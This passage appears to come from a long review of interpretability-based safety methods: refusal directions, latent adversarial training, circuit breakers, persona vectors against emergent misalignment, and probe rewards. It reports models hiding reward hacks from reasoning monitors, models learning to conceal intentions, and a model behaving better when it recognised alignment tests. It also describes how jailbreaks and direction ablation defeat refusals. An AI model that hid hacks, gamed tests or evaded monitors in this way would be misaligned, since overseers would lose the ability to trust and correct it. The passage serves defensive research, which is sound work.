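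In a more general test of this, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in ten groups of three to five similar features by how likely each was to change the answer to a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature most. Adding the words that each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. That is still much closer to guessing, so a developer has to steer with each candidate to find out which one works.

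## Can knowledge of internal safety mechanisms make refusals harder to break?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt or other manipulation that gets a model to comply anyway. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to still refuse. This takes a lot of computation, and a model that resists one kind of attack may still fail against another. Several research groups have therefore studied what refusals depend on inside a model and used the findings to design training methods. A good defence also has to avoid over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

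### What a refusal depends on

Safety training changes the first few words of a reply far more than the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with its base model. Given 330 harmful requests, the chat model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The two models assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but the differences were much smaller for later tokens. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

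A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People don't write examples in which the model starts to help with a crime and then refuses. And once a model reliably opens with a refusal, training almost never penalises what it would write after a different opening.

Refusals are also concentrated inside the model. Most of the defences below build on the work of Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that refusal in many chat models depends heavily on a single direction in the residual stream. Later studies describe a small group of directions, and others implicate particular attention heads and neurons. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compared three refusal-steering vectors obtained by different methods. A circuit that accounted for the effect of one vector also accounted for most of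 the effect of the others, whereas a random circuit twice as large accounted for less than 10%.

The repetitive openings may help to explain the single direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, points out that when a model learns to begin a refusal with a certain token, training pushes its activations towards that token's direction. If every refusal in the training data starts the same way, every example pushes in nearly the same direction. Stable rank measures how spread out these pushes are. For the opening tokens themselves, it is:

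stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The measure of variety in refusal openings is 1 if all refusals begin alike and 4 if four openings are equally common. In experiments on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, more varied openings were associated with more widely spread activations and with refusals that were harder to disable by intervening on a single direction in those activations. Varying the wording of refusals would be a protection that takes very little effort if it also works in larger models.

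### Teaching the model to recover

Qi and colleagues deepened the training of Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. Otherwise, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the model learned to break off and refuse. They also trained it to keep its original answers to harmless requests.

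When a reply already began with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases, and the retrained model did so in 3% to 5%. Retraining also cut the success rate of an automated search for text that makes a model comply, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

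This repair came from an analysis of output probabilities, without any search for heads or directions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reached a similar result by training in stages. Its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text, averaged over tokens 20 to 100, rose from 3.3 with standard training to 9.0 with staged training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), by contrast, bases its defence on activations. It found that a harmful reply can still be detected from a model's activations long after the reply has begun, most clearly after inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

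Later fine-tuning can weaken refusals and sometimes misaligns a model more broadly. Because refusals depend on the first tokens of a response, Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the probabilities of the first five during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples, Llama-2 complied with 88.9% of harmful requests without the penalty and 4.6% with it. How much the penalty limited the gains from fine-tuning varied by task. On maths problems, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% without the penalty but only to 37.4% with it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) protects the refusal directions instead of the tokens. Both methods help only when the developer controls the fine-tuning.

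### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training normally attacks the input. Latent adversarial training attacks the activations instead. Let f be the lower part of the model, which turns an input x into activations, and g the upper part, which turns activations into a reply. The objective is:

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ) ], with the length of δ at most ε

The inner step searches for the change δ that raises the loss L the most, making the desired reply y as unlikely as possible. The outer step adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives that reply anyway. The limit ε keeps δ small enough for the task to remain possible.

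Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that activations represent concepts more compactly than text or pixels do. A failure that would take a long search to trigger with an input might therefore take only a small change to the activations. In an image classifier, latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand such changes, protected against unfamiliar attacks better than input-level adversarial training did. It also beat training with random changes of the same size, so the gain did not come from noise alone. In a text classifier, the advantage over input-level training was only about 1%. In some settings, both kinds of adversarial training made a language model more responsive to a harmful trigger the researchers had planted in it.

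Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the inner step a more specific aim. It looks for the change that makes a particular harmful reply, ỹ, most likely:

min over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), ỹ )

They applied such changes at four evenly spaced layers, and only at the positions of the user's request. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. Attack success is the average over five kinds of attack. The harmless requests resemble the harmful ones in style.

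| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.8% | 100% | 63.8% | |
| Refusal training | 7.2% | 100% | 63.9% | 1 |
| Refusal training with adversarial training | 2.2% | 99.8% | 61.3% | 9 |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. The rest came from changing the input vectors and the activations together, which also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much the changes to the activations contributed on their own. The method needs access to the activations, but it doesn't use any finding about how refusal works or require anyone to know which activations matter.

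Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, later examined what Casper's version does to Llama-2-7B. After the training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, up from 54% in the original model, although the researchers had expected refusal to spread over more directions. When they disabled each model's own refusal direction, the original still refused 20.4% of harmful requests and the latent-trained model 16.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. A model trained with input-level attacks still refused 38.1%. Casper and colleagues had not designed their method for attackers who can alter activations, so this weakness matters mainly for models with public weights.

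### Training without the refusal direction

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) started from a finding about refusal. The researchers measured how four kinds of jailbreak changed three open models' activations for harmful requests. All four moved the activations against the refusal direction, making them more like those for harmless requests. When the researchers reset the activations to their usual level along that direction, the attacks largely stopped working. This is good causal evidence that quite different attacks depend on the same weakness.

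If so, a developer can imitate all of them without searching for prompts. During training, Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the activations for a random share p of the harmful requests, and taught the model to refuse regardless:

loss = − p × log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)
 − (1 − p) × log P(refusal | harmful request)
 − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

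Each term is an average over the training examples. The model has to learn to recognise harm from other evidence as well, and it runs with the direction in place when it is used. The direction changes as the weights change, so the researchers re-estimated it every four steps. This adds about half a forward pass per step, whereas latent adversarial training takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes.

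The table gives the average success rate of the four jailbreaks. The method in the third row is a form of adversarial training that searches for harmful changes to the input vectors and does not use the refusal direction.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.6% | 70.9% | 34.8% |
| Refusal training | 16.5% | 41.6% | 26.5% |
| Adversarial training on input vectors | 9.2% | 27.0% | 12.0% |
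| Training with the refusal direction removed | 7.8% | 18.4% | 9.2% |

Comparing the last two rows gives a rough idea of what the internal finding added. The fourth method does better in every model, but only by 11% to 17% of the total improvement over the original. Refusal training and generic adversarial training would have achieved the rest. This estimate is uncertain because the two methods also differ in which layers they disturb. A model trained with a random direction removed would have been a better control, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The finding's clearer benefit is that it reduces computation.

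The method had a much larger advantage when the researchers disabled the refusal direction. Llama-3-8B trained with the method complied with 10.4% of harmful requests, compared with at least 36.5% after any other training. But the method also disables this direction during training, so the result is weak evidence about how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks.

The side effects were modest. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.7 points. On harmless requests that sound risky, such as asking how to kill a computer process, the share answered rose from 97.2% to 97.6% for Llama, but fell from 92.4% to 88.4% for Mistral and from 89.2% to 88.7% for Gemma. The training data included 150 requests from the same collection, so over-refusal might be higher on other kinds of request.

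Yu and colleagues found that the remaining failures often involved language unlike the plain English requests they had used to estimate the direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which develops a similar defence, found that a direction recomputed during training was unstable and often no longer controlled refusal. The paper uses a fixed direction instead.

### Circuit breakers

A model that has been tricked into complying still has to write the harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, aimed their defence at this stage. They trained on harmful answers, harmless conversations and refusals, and kept a frozen copy of the original model for comparison:

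loss = a × max(0, cosine similarity of old and new activations on harmful text)
 + b × distance between old and new activations on everything else

For harmful text, the first term pushes the new activations towards a right angle with the old ones, where the cosine similarity is 0. Pushing them further does not reduce the loss. The second term keeps activations on all other text close to their old values. During training, a falls to half its starting value and b rises from zero to the same level. When the finished model starts to write something harmful, its activations shift away from their usual pattern and the text tends to become incoherent.

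Across ten tests, nine of them attacks, circuit breakers reduced the average rate of harmful replies from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. An adversarially trained Mistral averaged 31.7%. It did slightly better than the circuit-breaker version against the attack it had trained on (7.8% compared with 11.2%) but much worse when the reply already began harmfully (46.9% compared with 4.9%). The two Mistral models also had different training before the defences were added, so the defences may not explain the whole difference.

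Scores on general ability fell by less than 1%, but over-refusal rose. On a sample of real user conversations, the over-refusal rate went from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. *X-Boundary* (2025) attributes this kind of error to harmless requests whose activations lie close to those of harmful ones. Its method explicitly trains the model to separate the two sets of activations, and had the lowest over-refusal of the methods it compared.

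To build circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues chose two layers and let training determine how to change them, without looking for a circuit. They compared this with a simpler use of the same information, training probes on the same data to recognise harmful text from the activations and stopping the reply when a probe detected it. They set the detection threshold so that over-refusal was roughly the same as with circuit breakers.

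| Average over five tests | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.1% | 11.2% |

The linear probe achieved 80% of the improvement for Llama and 89% for Mistral without changing the models' weights. However, the attacks were not designed to get past a probe, and an attacker who knew about it might succeed more often.

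Circuit breakers have not held up against every later test. Zou and colleagues had reported failure rates of 9.6% and 15.7% when an attacker could alter the input vectors directly. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, changed how this test was run and raised the failure rate to 100%. This shows that a low failure rate may be due to a weak test, though the result may not carry over to attackers who can only type prompts, because the test requires access to the weights.

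*C-ΔΘ* (2026) comes closer to a repair based on localisation. It finds a circuit for refusal and edits only the weights inside it. Wherever over-refusal stayed at or below 10%, this balanced refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones better than any method it was compared with.

### Reasoning models that stop short of refusing

In reasoning models, a refusal can also fail between the reasoning and the answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied the probe at every token of the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the probe's refusal score rose as the model worked through a harmful request and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which form the fixed marker that ends the reasoning. The researchers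 call this drop the refusal cliff.

The probe may partly detect dangerous topics instead of an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary chat. Two observations suggest that it detects more than dangerous topics. Safer models end their reasoning with a similar marker but show little or no cliff, and changing the model's internals changed its replies.

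To find the cause, Yin and colleagues passed each attention head's output at the cliff through the probe. A few heads, mostly in later layers, lowered the refusal score. Ablating 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. They still advise against using ablation as a fix, because it may have side effects or trigger self-repair, and ordinary software for running models doesn't support it. Ablating many more heads could also make the text collapse.

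They used the probe to choose training examples instead. For each example, they subtracted the refusal score at the end of the reasoning from its highest earlier value. From about 40,000 examples, they picked the 700 with the largest drop and used them to train two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The results in the table are averaged over both models, and attack success is also averaged over two sets of harmful requests.

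| Training examples | Number | Attack success | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.1% | 44.1% |
| All | 40,000 | 1.6% | 41.8% |
| Chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 2.8% | 42.1% |
| Chosen by a language model | 5,616 | 3.5% | 42.3% |
| Chosen by the size of the cliff | 700 | 5.0% | 43.2% |

Models trained on under 2% of the data kept most of the safety gain. They lost less than 1 point on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with more than 2 points for models trained on all the data, but they failed about three times as often. The main results do not cover over-refusal.

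It is unclear how much of this is due to the probe. Shorter training would probably preserve more of a model's ability whichever examples a developer chose, and a few hundred refusals can have a large effect, as Qi and colleagues found with 256. Training on 700 randomly chosen examples would show whether the size of the cliff matters, but the main comparison includes no such model. The final method uses only the probe's scores, not the heads.

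## Can internal findings control what fine-tuning teaches a model?

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse more reliably, but it can also change the model in unintended ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a longer set of 48. Most of it disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The flaws alone therefore do not explain the effect, and what the examples imply about their author seems to matter.

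### A persona inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared in a model without safety training, and in models trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers.

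The researchers used an SAE to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer.
2. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
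4. They steered the misaligned models away from the same ten features to check that misalignment fell, and read the texts that activate each feature most.

The most influential feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it made the model answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

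This suggests an explanation for emergent misalignment. A model learns to imitate many kinds of people while learning to predict ordinary text. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice is an easy way to make bad advice more probable, so fine-tuning does that. But the same character also favours crime and cruelty, so the model's answers on other topics change too. Steering results in both directions support this explanation, but one feature does not fully account for the misalignment. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, and different training sets activated different mixtures of the ten features.

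### Detecting the change and reversing it

Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, the change in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature also gave an early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

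However, the researchers had chosen the feature because of its link to a problem they could already measure. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. Someone would then have to recognise it in that list without knowing what to look for. (Developers also use internal evidence to trace faults back to preference data.)

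Only 35 steps of training on secure code, about 120 examples, reduced the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The persona feature helped explain and detect the misalignment, but both repairs used only ordinary fine-tuning. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had still not returned to their original levels after 180 steps, and the model repaired with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

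Later studies found less complete recoveries. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3-70B model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty made misaligned answers less common but only partly restored its average alignment score. On a separate honesty test, the steered model did better than the original. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) compared two repairs on a small Gemma 3 model that works with images. Its misalignment score was about 41 after a round of harmless fine-tuning and about 50 after the best steering.

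### Removing a direction during training

It may be better to stop the model from learning the unwanted trait in the first place. Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning for this purpose in 2025. A developer finds the directions that represent unwanted concepts and removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a single direction u of length 1, the operation is:

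new activation = old activation − (old activation · u) u

If there are several directions, all at right angles to each other, the developer subtracts one such term for each. Changes along these directions can then no longer make the training answers more probable, so training does not favor them. Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction in the same way, but their aim was to teach the model to refuse without it.

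Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this kind of projection on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He found the directions before any harmful training:

1. Let the model write an answer under a neutral instruction.
2. Run the model on that answer twice, first after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless, then after a description of the same speaker as careful.
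3. Subtract one set of activations from the other. The words are identical, so the difference reflects who the model has been told is speaking.
4. Repeat this for many descriptions and keep the four directions that account for most of the differences.

The directions from four unrelated fields, including code, overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. This supports the idea that the model already has a general persona before anyone fine-tunes it on bad advice.

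Ordinary fine-tuning on narrow bad advice produced misaligned answers to 27.7% of general questions. When Nadaf projected out the persona directions throughout training, the figure was 0.0%. Projecting out the same number of random directions instead gave 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4%.

The timing and location of the change both mattered. Projecting the directions out of a model that had already learned the bad advice removed only about 36% of the misalignment. Removing them from the weight updates instead of the activations barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% compared with 26.7%. Nadaf also tried to edit the persona out of a finished model's weights. The edited model became misaligned again at the same steering strength as before, and about 97% of the persona signal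 had re-formed within the directions he had cleared. Nadaf found almost no special connection between the directions he edited and the ones fine-tuning had used, so the edits probably missed the weight changes that mattered.

With the successful projection, the model did not learn the narrow task either. Its score for giving bad advice in the trained field fell from 0.902 to zero. This is a drawback because a customer who fine-tunes a model wants it to learn what the data contain. The score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that makes all answers look better will lower it. Still, the experiment does not show that projection can block the broad change and still let the model learn the narrow task. It covers one model, and giving reckless advice may depend more heavily on a bad persona than other narrow tasks do.

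### Why adding a trait can prevent it

Preventative steering does the opposite. It comes from *Persona Vectors*, by Chen and colleagues (2025), and adds the unwanted trait to the activations during training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same questions under an instruction to be evil and an instruction to be helpful, and keep the answers that follow the instructions.
2. Compute a steering vector from the two sets of answers in the usual way. This is the persona vector, e.
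3. Throughout fine-tuning, add α × e to the activations at one layer.
4. Stop adding it when training ends.

The method works because training changes weights only as much as needed to fit the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that with the vector added, the model no longer has to shift in that direction itself.

An invented example shows how this works. A developer trains a model on bad medical advice, which pushes the score of bad medical answers up to 6. Two quantities affect the scores, and both start at zero. "Persona" is a general bad character, and "narrow" is a change that applies only to medicine:

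score of a bad medical answer = 2 × persona + narrow

score of a bad answer on other topics = 2 × persona

Persona has twice the effect on the medical score, so training changes the persona twice as fast. The last two columns give the scores after training, when the developer has stopped intervening.

| Change during training | Persona learned | Narrow learned | Medical score | Score on other topics |
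|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Project out persona | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Add 2 to persona | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Add 3 to persona | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 2 from persona | 4.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

Adding 3 to persona immediately raises the medical score to 6, so the model has nothing left to learn. Once the developer removes the vector, the model has neither the trait nor the narrow lesson, because the vector was producing both. Projection instead forces the model to learn the lesson another way. If there is no other way, the model learns nothing, which may be what happened in Nadaf's experiment.

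The last row shows why steering away from a bad trait during training can backfire. The model has to learn more of the trait to offset what the developer subtracts, and the extra remains after the subtraction stops. Nadaf cites a 2026 experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt gave the same explanation, though they ran each condition only once.

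### How preventative steering compares

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared preventative steering with four methods that do not use persona vectors. Inoculation prompting applies the same logic as preventative steering, but in words, by putting the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant" in the prompt during training. The KL penalty penalises any drift from the original model's output probabilities. The last two methods add 5% harmless examples to the training data. These are either random or chosen because misaligned models assign them much lower probability than the original model does, with refusals left out.

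The first three columns of figures are averages over four harmful datasets (code, law, medicine and security) for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which a smaller model learned to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning, starting from 66.3% accuracy.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Bad answers in the trained field | Incoherent general answers | Maths accuracy |
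|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 90.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 38.3% |
| Evil instruction in the prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 91.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 87.7% |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 91.3% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | |

Preventative steering reduced broad misalignment the most. A high figure in the second column is desirable because it shows that the model still learns what the data teach. The effect of steering on this figure depended on the field. The model still learned to write insecure code (51.3% of answers, compared with 51.6% without a defence), but bad legal advice fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. In terms of the invented example, the model seems to have a route to insecure code that does not depend on the persona, but mostly lacks one for bad legal advice.

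Steering did not interfere with fine-tuning on harmless tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had hardly seen, accuracy was 48.8% with steering and 41.6% without. Adding an evil persona does not help the model with Faroese, so the model still has to learn the task from the training data. The KL penalty, by contrast, stopped the model from learning arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, because the correct answers are very different from the original model's.

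In reinforcement learning, however, steering lowered accuracy well below its starting point, and a vector one-fifth as strong produced no improvement. This is probably because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, and the vector makes those attempts worse. In ordinary fine-tuning the training answers are fixed, so the vector cannot affect them.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that the best defence overall is harmless examples selected using the models' output probabilities rather than internal directions. This fits Orgad and colleagues' view that alignment still relies on fine-tuning and choosing data rather than on interventions based on understanding the model. Preventative steering remains a reasonable choice for ordinary fine-tuning when coherence matters more than learning every detail of the data.

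### Training only a few heads

An older approach limits which parts of the model can learn. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used it against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They asked models a question and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-2-13B Chat wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.9% of questions and changed 81.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

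They used path patching to compare this challenge with one in which the user agrees ("I do think that is true, are you sure?"). For each attention head, they measured how much replacing its output changed the score of "Apologies" relative to "Yes". Only about 4% of heads had a notable effect. Ablating those heads one after another reduced the share of apologies from 100% to 18%, which is good evidence that these heads help cause the behaviour.

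The researchers then restored the heads and fine-tuned only their weights on better answers, a method they call pinpoint tuning. It reduced sycophancy about as much as fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes more, with much less damage to arithmetic and coding. Some of that benefit may come simply from training so few weights.

The models date from 2023, and the method addresses behaviour that a developer wants to change, not behaviour that fine-tuning introduces by accident. Nadaf tested a related restriction against emergent misalignment, blocking weight changes in the directions that harmful fine-tuning had used most. The share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much worse at portraying a bad character on request.

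### Using a probe as the reward

All these methods use an internal finding to limit what training changes, but a developer can also use one to decide what training rewards. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer, as in maths, but checking every factual claim in a long text takes a lot of work.

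Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as a cheap substitute. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to make up fewer facts. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro label claims in the model's answers with the help of web searches, and trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the labels. The pipeline then works as follows:

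1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is made up (AUROC 0.94 on validation data kept out of its training).
2. For each suspicious claim, the model decides whether to keep it, retract it or correct it, and writes a suitable passage.
3. A third or fourth probe, depending on the choice, estimates whether the retraction or correction solves the problem.
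4. The model receives a reward and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights.

The reward is a product, so a passage has to do well on all three parts:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma judges the first two. The researchers estimate that computing the probes' scores for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 for using Gemini with web searches.

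The finished system made up 58% fewer facts than the original model, but most of this did not come from a change in the model's ordinary answers. The reduction has three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer mistakes in the first place.
- 13 points came from retractions and corrections that resolved a false claim.
- 35 points came from inserting these passages while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more careful.

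The second and third parts require the probes to keep running when people use the model, and the 58% figure also relies on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Without the inserted passages, the trained model achieved a 31% reduction. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction with the same monitoring and inserted passages, so much of the benefit comes from using the probes as a monitor. The probes caught only 56% of false claims. Of the claims they caught, the system corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

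The side effects were small. Without inserted passages, the trained model made as many claims per answer as before, about 63, so the accuracy gain did not come from saying less. MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and other benchmarks barely changed. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades, so any consistent errors would affect both. The researchers also checked examples by hand.

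### Changing the signal instead of the behaviour

A serious objection to this kind of training is that a model can earn a higher reward without behaving better, by changing whatever the probe measures. The developer then gains nothing and loses a way to detect the problem. The essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the signals they use to detect misbehavior.

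Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The new model therefore can't raise its reward by rearranging its own activations. It would have to write text that produces misleading activations in the copy, and the checks on legibility and relevance make that harder. Gemini's grades also improved during training, so the model's behaviour seems to have improved along with the probes' scores. But training lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers accept that further optimisation could change the result.

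*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward hacking penalty to another signal, the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

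Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and the number rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned hacks quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% figure is based on word counts, so it greatly overstates the penalty's success. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any released model. Google uses it to illustrate why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

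The parallel with probes is inexact because a model can leave a word out of its reasoning without changing its answer, but can't as easily change how a frozen copy represents a false claim. The amount of optimisation also matters. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that rewarding models according to a monitor's reading of their reasoning made them more capable and better aligned when the optimisation was light, but that with more optimisation they learned to hide their intentions.

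A developer who trains on one internal signal should therefore keep another out of training to check the result. The same precaution makes sense for projection and preventative steering, even though neither rewards a model for a probe's reading. If a developer blocks the persona directions during training, low activity in those directions is weak evidence that the model is safe, since it may have learned the same behaviour in another way. Testing the model on unfamiliar questions would be more informative.

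## How do AI developers use internal evidence to trace and repair faults?

Testing a model on unfamiliar questions is informative only if the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025, when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

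### Auditing a model that recognises tests

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to test how much the model's good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested. They computed a vector from two prompts, one describing a test and the other a conversation with a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations during the alignment tests.

Subtracting the vector raised the measured rate of misalignment from zero to roughly 8%, so the perfect score had depended at least partly on the model recognising the tests. Nanda and colleagues raise the possibility that the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour directly, but they doubt that this explains the result. One way to check is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length, which should leave the rate near zero. The 8% does not predict the rate in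 ordinary use, because the steering only partly solved the problem and the tests are artificial.

The steering fixed the test without changing the model. The alternative, writing more realistic tests, is difficult when a model can detect that another language model wrote the text. With access to the activations, the team could avoid this problem while understanding very little about how the model recognises a test. The vector from a single pair of prompts worked better than anything the team got from SAEs.

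### Tracing faults to preference data

An audit can reveal a fault without showing where the model learned it. To find that out, researchers need the training data, which many developers keep private. Ai2, the research institute behind the Olmo models, publishes its data, training recipes and intermediate model versions. Researchers at Goodfire used these to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

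The main dataset was Dolci, a set of about 260,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Preference training makes the preferred responses more probable relative to the rejected ones. The model may therefore learn anything that distinguishes the two, whether or not the developers intended it.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe a way to predict these lessons before training:

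1. Train an SAE on the activations of the model as it is before preference training.
2. Run both responses in every pair through the model, and record which features are active in each.
3. Group features that tend to be active together, since one behaviour often involves many narrow features.
4. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response is the preferred one.
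5. For each group of pairs, check whether a group of features is more common in the preferred or the rejected responses.

In step 5, a feature scores +1 if it is active only in the preferred response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise. The prediction is:

signal = average score in this group of pairs − average score in all other pairs

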